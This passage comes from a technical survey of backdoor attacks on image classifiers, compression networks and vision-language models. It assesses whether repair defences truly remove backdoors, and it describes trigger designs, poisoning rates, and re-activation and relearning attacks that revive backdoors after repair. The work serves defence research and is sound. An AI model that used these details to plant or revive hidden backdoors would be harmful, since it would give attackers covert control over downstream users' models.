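FTrojan's designers reported that NAD at its default settings hardly reduced their attack's ASR. Those settings may have left the backdoor in NAD's teacher model, which would make NAD fail, but the designers did not report whether the teacher still had it. In BackdoorBench, NAD at fixed settings failed just as badly on Blended, a pixel-space attack, so its failure on FTrojan does not show that frequency-domain triggers are harder to remove.

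The evidence against this explanation is that NAD's learning rate starts at 0.1 by default, twice the rate at which the teacher stopped responding to the white square in the audit. Learning rates from different programs aren't directly comparable, because batch size, schedule and the network's earlier training also matter. Still, the default was not obviously too low, and a higher one might fail as well.

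Only a rerun can show whether FTrojan survived because of the original settings or because of its trigger. Someone would have to plant FTrojan, fine-tune teachers at several learning rates, and record each teacher's ASR and clean accuracy before training any students. If a higher learning rate produces an accurate teacher without the backdoor, and its student also loses the backdoor, the original settings explain the survival. If FTrojan survives at every learning rate that leaves the network usable, while a Blended backdoor planted at the same poisoning rate disappears, the trigger explains it. Nobody in the work discussed here has run this comparison.

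### What a fair test has to report

The failures in the audit suggest what readers need in order to judge a claim that a backdoor survives repair, or that a repair removes it:

- The report should describe how the attacker trained the network, including the poisoning rate, the number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule. It should give the ASR and clean accuracy of every network before repair.
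- It should give the defender's learning rate, number of steps and number of clean images, and confirm that the program chose those images independently of the poisoned ones. For a claim of survival, the learning rates should extend upwards until clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.
- For NAD, it should include the teacher's ASR. For pruning, it should name the layers and confirm that the pruned channels are still silent after fine-tuning.
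- The same code should repair a white-square backdoor and a Blended backdoor at the same poisoning rate. The white square shows whether the repair works at all, and Blended shows whether a frequency-domain trigger is harder to remove than another trigger that covers the whole image.
- The researchers should choose every setting by a rule that a defender could follow, without looking at the ASR. If they also report the best result from a search, they should label it as such.
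- The same repair should also run on a never-poisoned twin, so that readers can see how much accuracy it costs when there is no backdoor.
- The results should cover several networks trained from different random seeds, with the number cleared as well as the average. An average ASR of 50% could mean that every network is half repaired, or that half of them are not repaired at all.

Such a test is feasible on small networks. Xu and colleagues needed 118 GPU-hours to produce their main table, which covers seven attacks and up to eight repair methods.

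## Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

So far, a repair has counted as successful if the original trigger stopped working. Some researchers argue that this test is too weak, because repair often breaks the link between one trigger and the target class but leaves much of the network's altered internal behaviour in place. A different input or a little more training may then bring the backdoor back.

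The attack success rate (ASR) can make a partial repair look complete because it only counts changes in the predicted class. Suppose that the trigger adds 12 points to the "aeroplane" score, and that on every test image of another class this score is normally 6 to 10 points below the highest score. The network then classifies all of these images as aeroplanes when the trigger is present, so the ASR is 100%. If repair cuts the trigger's contribution to 5 points, the ASR falls to 0%, although about two-fifths of the effect remains. If the network's response is proportional to the trigger's strength, doubling that strength adds 10 points, and the network again classifies almost all of the images as aeroplanes.

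### Other inputs that reach the target class

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for such remnants in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They repaired backdoored networks with neural attention distillation (NAD), which trains a network to imitate a teacher's attention maps, and with BAN, which adds harmful noise to the neurons during fine-tuning. They then searched for image changes other than the original trigger that would make the repaired network choose the target class. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

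| Attack | Original trigger after NAD | Other inputs after NAD | Original trigger after BAN | Other inputs after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92 | 63.38 | 11.73 | 80.88 |
| WaNet | 10.37 | 68.06 | 8.58 | 81.96 |
| Blended | 7.86 | 79.11 | 9.44 | 87.48 |
| Input-Aware | 10.43 | 85.02 | 21.13 | 74.22 |

Judged by attack success rate, nearly all of these repairs worked. The original triggers also had a success rate of about 10% on networks without a backdoor, as expected by chance. The NAD results can't be explained by a backdoored teacher, because the teacher here was trained only on clean data.

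The high rates for other inputs are harder to interpret, because the study doesn't report how often the same search succeeds on a network that never had a backdoor. NAD's clean teacher would have been a suitable control. A network trained the same way but without poisoned data, which Xu and colleagues use to measure lost accuracy, would have been even better.

Abad, Franch and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate could come from ordinary weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, so their search favours changes that shift the network's features in the same direction as the original trigger does. But a white square also shifts a clean network's features in some direction, and the same search could look for inputs that shift them further that way. Without the search's success rate on a clean network, it is unclear how much the backdoor contributed.

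The WaNet result suggests that the search exploits more than the backdoor. In the study's main results, the WaNet trigger had an ASR of 60.29% before any repair, so the inputs found by the search had a higher success rate on the repaired networks than the original trigger had on an unrepaired one. The size of the permitted change also matters, since a large enough change can fool almost any network. The limit is 32 grey levels per pixel in the paper's main text but eight in its appendix.

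### Altering the original trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, included clean networks and also tested LF, the smooth low-frequency trigger. They looked for a single small addition to the original trigger, at most 13 grey levels per pixel, that would work on many images. They considered one attacker who could read the network's weights and another who could only submit images and see the resulting scores.

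The table shows their ASRs, in per cent, for LF on CIFAR-10. SAU trains the network to resist harmful changes to its inputs, and feature shift tuning (FST) replaces the network's last layer.

| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, with access to weights | Altered trigger, with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 75.47 | 99.41 | 17.01 |
| FT-SAM | 6.43 | 97.40 | 89.28 |
| SAU | 2.49 | 90.74 | 23.08 |
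| FST | 5.43 | 98.18 | 1.16 |

FT-SAM, SAU and FST all reduced the ASR of LF's original trigger to below 7%, but an attacker with access to the weights could raise it above 90% again. Results for BadNets, which uses a patch trigger, were similar, with the attacker reaching ASRs of 93% to 98% after the same three defences. By this test, no more of the backdoor survives with LF than with a patch trigger.

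The attacker who could only send queries was less reliable, and the altered LF trigger did worse than the original against NAD and FST. FST's new last layer may have stopped the backdoor from influencing the prediction. However, when the attacker prepared the alteration on other repaired networks, the LF trigger reached an attack success rate of 80.09% against FST.

On CIFAR-10, the search with access to the weights succeeded 85.00% of the time on networks that had never had a backdoor, compared with an average of 93.92% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 56.98% on clean networks and 59.93% on repaired ones. The averages for repaired networks cover 42 combinations of attack and repair, and in ten of them the original trigger still had an ASR above 10%. Without those ten failed repairs, the query-only average is about 55.5%, slightly below the figure for clean networks.

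The gap was wider on other datasets. With access to the weights, the search succeeded on 67.14% of attempts against repaired traffic-sign networks and 53.33% against clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the rates were 71.04% and 39.76%. Repaired networks seem easier to fool, but on CIFAR-10 most of the attacker's success doesn't depend on a backdoor.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also compared the networks' internal responses. In each layer of the backdoored network, they selected the channels with the largest trigger-activated change (TAC). They then measured how closely the same channels in the repaired network and in a clean network matched them on triggered images. From these similarities they computed a "backdoor existence coefficient":

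BEC = average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

Here S_repaired and S_clean are each network's similarity to the backdoored network, with 1 meaning identical. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. Many repaired networks had high coefficients even when their ASR was close to zero, especially those repaired with FST. This fits FST's design, since a new last layer can ignore a channel that still detects the trigger.

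But a repaired network inherits its channels from the backdoored one, while a separately trained clean network may use the same positions for different features. This shared origin alone could give the repaired network a coefficient well above 0. Repeating the calculation on channels that barely respond to the trigger would show how large this effect is.

### What repair takes from the attacker

Defenders can reply that optimised inputs, called adversarial examples, are well known to fool networks without backdoors too. If a repaired network had to resist all of them, it would have to meet a standard that clean networks fail.

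Disabling the original trigger also makes the attack harder. Before repair, one fixed pattern worked on nearly every image, and the attacker could use it without access to the network, for example by printing it on a sticker. The alternative inputs in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* must be calculated separately for each image using the network's weights. Zhu, Liang and Wu's altered triggers are reusable, but finding them requires access to the weights, up to 10,000 queries per image, or similar networks to practise on. An attacker who has already put stickers on road signs can't update them this way.

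Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tried to separate leftover backdoors from ordinary weaknesses. The first input changes they optimised also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for changes that fooled a network repaired using the true trigger. The resulting changes raised the ASR on networks with ordinary repairs by 66.13 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean networks. This is better evidence of a leftover backdoor than a high ASR alone, but it is not conclusive, because the search favoured changes that would not fool a clean network, and any two networks have somewhat different weaknesses.

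### Learning the trigger a second time

Another test for remnants is how quickly a repaired network relearns the trigger. Sha and colleagues removed a BadNets backdoor from a CIFAR-10 network by fine-tuning, then trained the network on poisoned data again. With 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR returned to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean network needed seven to reach a similar level. With 1% poisoned, repaired networks needed three to six epochs and the clean network needed 15.

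Networks repaired with super-fine-tuning relearned the backdoor more slowly than networks repaired with another defence. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their ASR after three epochs was 2.3%, compared with 76.3% for the others. Sha and colleagues repeated the experiment with LF, but show those results only as curves.

This test assumes an attacker who knows the old trigger and can retrain the network. Such an attacker could also plant a new backdoor in a clean network, so saving five epochs is a small advantage. The test is more useful for measuring how much of the backdoor the network has kept. The result could also matter to a user who trains a repaired network further on data from an untrusted source, where a few poisoned images might be enough to restore the backdoor.

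Min and colleagues tested how few poisoned images could bring a backdoor back. They retrained CIFAR-10 networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, including either five with a BadNets trigger (here a small checkerboard patch) or one with a Blended trigger made of random noise. The original poisoning rate was 5%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent before and after retraining.

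| Network | BadNets before | BadNets after | Blended before | Blended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 8.12 |
| Repaired using the true trigger | 0.94 | 1.08 | 3.37 | 4.93 |
| ANP | 4.24 | 100.00 | 0.30 | 54.93 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 | 100.00 | 2.01 | 78.93 |
| FST | 0.78 | 100.00 | 0.81 | 99.87 |
| PAM | 1.14 | 3.90 | 1.67 | 2.69 |

Five images completely restored the BadNets backdoor after adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), FT-SAM and FST, but had no such effect on a clean network. This is the strongest evidence that part of a backdoor can remain when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. Min and colleagues chose small numbers of images because ten images with the checkerboard patch would have significantly raised a clean network's ASR too. Repaired networks therefore differ from clean ones in how quickly they acquire the backdoor, and the test has to stop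 before the clean network acquires it too.

Min and colleagues repaired one backdoored network by fine-tuning it on correctly labelled images containing the true trigger, which an ordinary defender can't do. This network did not relearn the trigger quickly, so a history of poisoning and repair can't by itself explain why the other repaired networks did.

They then mixed the weights of each backdoored network, W₀, with those of its repaired version, W₁:

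W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

At t = 0 this gives the backdoored network and at t = 1 the repaired one. With ordinary repairs, the ASR had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored network's share of the mix was somewhat more than half. With the true-trigger repair, the ASR stayed at 2% or less over the same range, and the backdoor returned only when that share exceeded 80%. Ordinary repair seems to stop soon after the trigger fails, which leaves the network close to weights at which the trigger still works.

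PAM, the repair method that Min and colleagues developed in response, is designed to move the weights further from the backdoored ones. At each step it moves the network partway back towards the backdoored weights, computes the gradient there using a reconstructed trigger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. PAM worked well in their tests. In a later comparison, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network repaired with PAM relearned the BadNets trigger to an ASR of 58.10%.

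That comparison also included SIG, the striped frequency-domain trigger. Retraining raised SIG's ASR from 4.04% to 69.62% after PAM, and from 11.95% to 71.17% after ANP. BI-BAU, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, fine-tunes the network on inputs designed to imitate triggered images. Retraining raised the ASR less after BI-BAU, from 0.46% to 33.77%, but BI-BAU reduced clean accuracy from 88.81% to 82.29%. When Zhu and colleagues repaired the network with the true SIG trigger, the ASR stayed at zero after retraining.

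Knowing the trigger did not always help this much. After a repair that used the true Refool trigger (a faint reflection), retraining raised the attack success rate from 2.60% to 70.80%.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar relearning in a model that handles both images and text. After fine-pruning or channel Lipschitzness pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. The comparison doesn't include a model that never had the backdoor, so it can't show how much faster the pruned models learned the backdoor than a clean model would.

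### Three meanings of removal

Much of the disagreement comes from using "removed" for three different results. The weakest is that the original trigger no longer works, which is all a low ASR shows. This is enough against an attacker who can't change the trigger. ANP removed the backdoors in this sense from every FTrojan network that Xu and colleagues tested.

A stronger meaning of "gone" is that nearby triggers fail too. For a frequency-domain trigger, these could include a stronger version of the same wave, a wave at a neighbouring frequency, or the same stripes shifted sideways. Researchers can test these variants without optimising anything, so the results would be less likely to reflect a general weakness to adversarial examples. They would still need to try them on a clean network, because strong stripes can cause errors in any classifier. They also have to define how near a trigger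 must be, since a large enough change can turn one trigger into any other.

The strongest meaning is that nobody can tell the repaired network from one that was never poisoned. Zhu and colleagues define complete removal along these lines:

f_repaired(x) = f_clean(x) and f_repaired(x′) = f_clean(x′)

where x is a clean image and x′ is the same image with the trigger. Taken literally, this is too strict, because two clean networks trained from different random seeds already disagree about some images. A practical version would ask whether the repaired network's results fall within the normal range for clean networks. That includes its accuracy on each class. Song and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning a backdoor can damage the target class more than the others, and a network damaged in this way would fail the test despite its low ASR.

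The definition also covers only the network's outputs. A network could match a clean one on every image and still contain channels that detect the trigger, which further training could reconnect. The relearning tests check for this, and most of the repairs tested fail.

For frequency-domain triggers, the evidence beyond the original trigger's ASR comes from LF and SIG. Both backdoors can return after an apparently successful repair, as patch-trigger backdoors can. None of these studies tested FTrojan or Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger, so it is unknown whether backdoors with these fainter triggers can also return. Testing them would especially require a clean control, because ordinary networks are already sensitive to many of the frequencies these triggers use. A network that had never seen FTrojan might also learn it quickly, and fast relearning after repair would then be weak evidence of what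 the repair had left behind.

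## Whether results from small image classifiers hold for larger models

Most repair experiments so far have used small convolutional classifiers and images 32 pixels wide. There are a few exceptions, such as Hammoud and Ghanem's pruning of a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues tried FTrojan on ImageNet photographs and on faces, but they tested neural attention distillation (NAD) only on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

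Unlike small image classifiers, many larger models have several separately trained parts, only one of which the user retrains, and many produce text or images instead of a class. Researchers have planted frequency-domain triggers in such models but have seldom tried to repair the models afterwards.

### A frequency trigger for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt. An image encoder turns the image into features, a smaller part called the projector or adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes a reply. In one such model, BLIP-2, the language model alone has 2.7 billion weights, about 250 times as many as ResNet-18.

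Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, planted backdoors in BLIP-2 and two similar models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Like FIBA's, their trigger mixes some of another picture's amplitudes into an image. They trained only the projector, on data in which 40% of the images carried the trigger. The backdoored model still describes a triggered image or answers the question about it, but adds text that the attacker chose. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on two captioning datasets and two visual question-answering datasets.

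| Model | Flickr8k captions | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8 | 83.6 | 92.4 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA | 98.4 | 54.5 | 79.6 | 89.6 |

The trigger was less reliable on COCO, perhaps because its pictures and captions are more varied. A BadNets patch in BLIP-2 reached 99.2% there.

Prodhan and colleagues' trigger is not especially small, although they describe it as imperceptible. At the default strength, its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is about 27.7 decibels, which makes it only slightly fainter than the white patch on CIFAR-10 (25.7) and much stronger than FTrojan (41.0). Its structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, is 0.90. Reducing the other picture's share of the mixture from 15% to 5% raised the PSNR to about 33 decibels but lowered the ASR to between 20% and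 32%.

They tested five defences: JPEG compression, Gaussian blur and three methods for detecting triggered images. They did not test fine-tuning on clean data or pruning, so their results give no evidence on whether either would remove the backdoor. Filtering had mixed success. On Flickr8k, blur reduced the attack success rate from 98.4% to 8.5% for LLaVA, but only from 99.8% to 75.9% for InstructBLIP.

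A defender could test whether fine-tuning the projector on clean captions, at several learning rates, removes the backdoor. The test should also include lower poisoning rates, because a backdoor planted with 40% of the data might be unusually easy to remove. For several attacks on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning worked better at the highest poisoning rates.

The models responded mainly to the low-frequency part of the trigger, which had an ASR of 50% to 56% on its own, while the middle and high parts never exceeded 4%. This does not necessarily contradict the results for FTrojan, whose high-frequency versions worked best on small classifiers. The low-frequency part changed the image about seven to eight times as much as the other two, because photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies. Prodhan and colleagues also isolated the parts only at test time, after training the models on the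 full trigger. A model trained on a strong high-frequency trigger might learn it well.

### Repairing a network that compresses images

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, tested repair on backdoored image-compression networks, in which an encoder turns a picture into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. The attacker supplies a backdoored encoder. The trigger changes middle-frequency DCT coefficients by amounts that a second network computes for each image. Triggered images have a PSNR of about 46 decibels, so the trigger is fainter than FTrojan's.

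The backdoors had four aims. Two were to mislead software that analyses the rebuilt picture, for example to recognise a face. The repair tests cover only the other two, which were to attack the compression itself, either by making the compressed file much larger or by ruining the rebuilt picture. In one network, the first kind of attack raised the file size from 0.26 to 9.45 bits per pixel. In two of the networks, the second kind reduced the average PSNR of the output to about 4 decibels, compared with around 30 for a normal output.

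Both backdoors survived fine-tuning on 5,000 clean photographs for 100 epochs. The attacks weakened slightly at first but remained strong, while performance on clean images did not change. But the learning rate was 0.00001, a tenth of the attackers' starting rate when they planted the backdoor. Sha and colleagues consider such gentle fine-tuning inadequate, and Yu and colleagues report no test at a higher rate.

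They then pruned channels from the encoder's output. The backdoor that ruins pictures still worked after they removed half the channels, and the one that enlarges files weakened only gradually. However, removing 20% of the channels reduced the PSNR of clean pictures to below 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of more than 25 grey levels per pixel. Pruning therefore ruined the network before it removed either backdoor, as it did in several tests on classifiers.

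The backdoors may have survived for reasons other than the trigger's frequencies. Yu and colleagues optimised the trigger and the encoder together, which gives the attacker more control than poisoning a training set does. They also did not repair a network backdoored with a different kind of trigger for comparison. That would have been difficult for the file-size attack, because a white patch and a faint Hello Kitty picture often failed to produce a working backdoor.

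### Stripes in a pretrained encoder

Users often download an encoder trained on many photographs and fine-tune all of it for a new task, which can change the network far more than a typical repair does. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in this setting, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then adapted to RESISC, a set of satellite and aerial images in 45 classes.

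Jin and colleagues compared several triggers, none of which changed any pixel by more than eight grey levels. Two were fixed patterns, a sine wave and random noise. Both could produce a high attack success rate (ASR) just after poisoning, but fine-tuning the whole network on clean RESISC images largely removed the backdoors. A trigger optimised against simulated fine-tuned networks still had an ASR of 87.05% after fine-tuning.

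The sine wave result supports the view that strong fine-tuning can remove a frequency-domain backdoor, and extends the evidence to a larger network. However, before releasing the encoder, the attacker trains it to stop responding to the trigger, so that the backdoor stays hidden until the user's fine-tuning brings it back. With the sine wave, this training may have partly removed the backdoor before the user did any fine-tuning.

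Adapting a network to a new task can also reduce its accuracy on the original one. In the runs with the optimised trigger, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.58% to 28.96% during adaptation. That doesn't matter to a defender who only wants to classify satellite images, but one who wants to keep the network's original abilities cannot change it as much.

### Frozen parts and small adapters

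Fine-tuning can only change the weights the user chooses to train. If the backdoor is in an encoder and the user freezes the encoder, training a new classifier on top may leave the backdoor intact, as Sha and colleagues found with BadEncoder. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier attack whose success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer instead of freezing some.

FreqDoor is different because the attacker changes only the projector. The encoder was never trained on the trigger, but its output still contains enough information for the projector to detect it. Fine-tuning the projector therefore can't remove that information from the encoder's output, but it could stop the information from producing the attacker's text. The defender can also compare the encoder and language model with their public versions to check that nobody has altered them.

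Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so users often train a small adapter instead. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) points out that most existing defences assume the defender can adjust all the weights. A common kind of adapter, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds a trainable correction:

W + BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin side of each matrix is 8, the user trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

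Training fewer weights may not always leave more of a backdoor in place. In a single run with their optimised trigger, Jin and colleagues used LoRA to train 2.54% of a ResNet-18's parameters. The ASR afterwards was 54.98%, compared with an average of 54.10% after full fine-tuning. They designed this attack to survive fine-tuning, so the comparison may not apply to an ordinary frequency-domain trigger.

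*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* suggests that the number of trainable weights may matter less than the direction in which they move. The study examines the update that an attacker makes to an adapter:

ΔW = W − W₀

where W₀ is the public pretrained version and W is the backdoored one. It extracts the five directions in which the update is strongest and compares them with those of a clean update. For each of six attacks on LLaVA, most of the directions lay within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing the outlying direction reduced the ASR to about zero.

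A direction in this sense can involve every neuron. In the earlier example of a backdoor spread over 400 channels, the attacker raised 200 weights by 0.3 and lowered the other 200 by 0.3. Pruning cannot isolate this backdoor because it uses all 400 channels. But the change is a single pattern of increases and decreases, and subtracting it from the weights removes the backdoor completely. A very small adapter could make this correction, but ordinary training on clean images may never produce it.

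The study's measurements fit this account. After clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) or channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), the update kept at least 93% of its original squared size along the outlying directions. The method proposed in the study, OrthoPurify, reduced this to at most 17%. It starts from the public weights W₀, fine-tunes them on clean data for a few steps, and removes the directions of the attacker's update that have no close match in the clean one:

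W_repaired = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

where the columns of D are the directions to remove. A defender who has only a finished classifier, without the pretrained version it came from, cannot do this.

All six attacks (including a patch and two triggers that alter most of the image, Blended and WaNet) left the same kind of trace. None has a trigger defined by frequency. FreqDoor would be a natural next test because its backdoor also sits entirely in the part that connects the encoder to the language model.

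*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that works while the model processes each input. Like input screening, it doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor remains in them. On a LLaVA model tuned with LoRA, it reduced the ASR of three attacks from at least 98% to about 5% or less.

### Resized images and transformers

Large models usually accept images of a fixed size, so software shrinks most photographs first. This can weaken a trigger before it reaches the network. If the software halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two group of pixels, FTrojan's high-frequency wave, at index (31,31), keeps about 0.2% of its strength, and its middle-frequency wave, at (15,15), keeps about 55%. A trigger made of six broad stripes across the whole photograph hardly changes.

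An attacker who can submit images at the model's input size avoids having the trigger weakened by resizing. Someone who posts ordinary photographs online may need a lower-frequency or stronger trigger. Researchers who test repair should add the trigger after resizing. Otherwise, they may credit the repair with a drop in attack success rate that the resizing caused.

A network's design can also change how a trigger behaves. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide the picture into square tiles and compare each tile with all the others. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a patch trigger in one place and then moved it around the image. In a small convolutional network, the ASR averaged only about 10% over all positions, because the patch worked almost nowhere except in its original place. In a vision transformer trained with a faint patch in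 the centre, the ASR averaged 79.76%. The two networks were trained on different datasets, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. The experiments did not include a frequency-domain trigger, so they don't show whether one would be easier or harder to remove from a transformer.

### Success without a target class

For models that write text, the ASR is usually the share of replies that contain the attacker's words. In the study of outlying directions, the target phrase was "you have been hacked lol". A clean model would almost never write this, so even a low ASR after repair would be a sign that some of the backdoor remained. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, an ASR of 10% can be no better than chance.

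Counting exact phrases can also make a repair look too successful. A model that writes half of the phrase, or paraphrases it, may count as repaired even though the trigger still affects its reply. The trigger can also affect the rest of the reply. Prodhan and colleagues removed the attacker's words from BLIP-2's replies before comparing them with human-written captions. On COCO, the replies to triggered images still scored lower on matching short runs of words, at 0.235 compared with 0.306 for clean images. A repair could therefore stop the model from adding the attacker's text without restoring caption quality.

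Attacks on file size or picture quality have no natural attack success rate. If a repair reduced a triggered file from 9.45 to 2 bits per pixel, it would remove most of the effect, but the file would still be almost eight times its normal size. Whether that counts as removal depends on how much extra storage the user can tolerate, so researchers need to report the sizes of clean and triggered files after repair, not just whether the attack succeeded.
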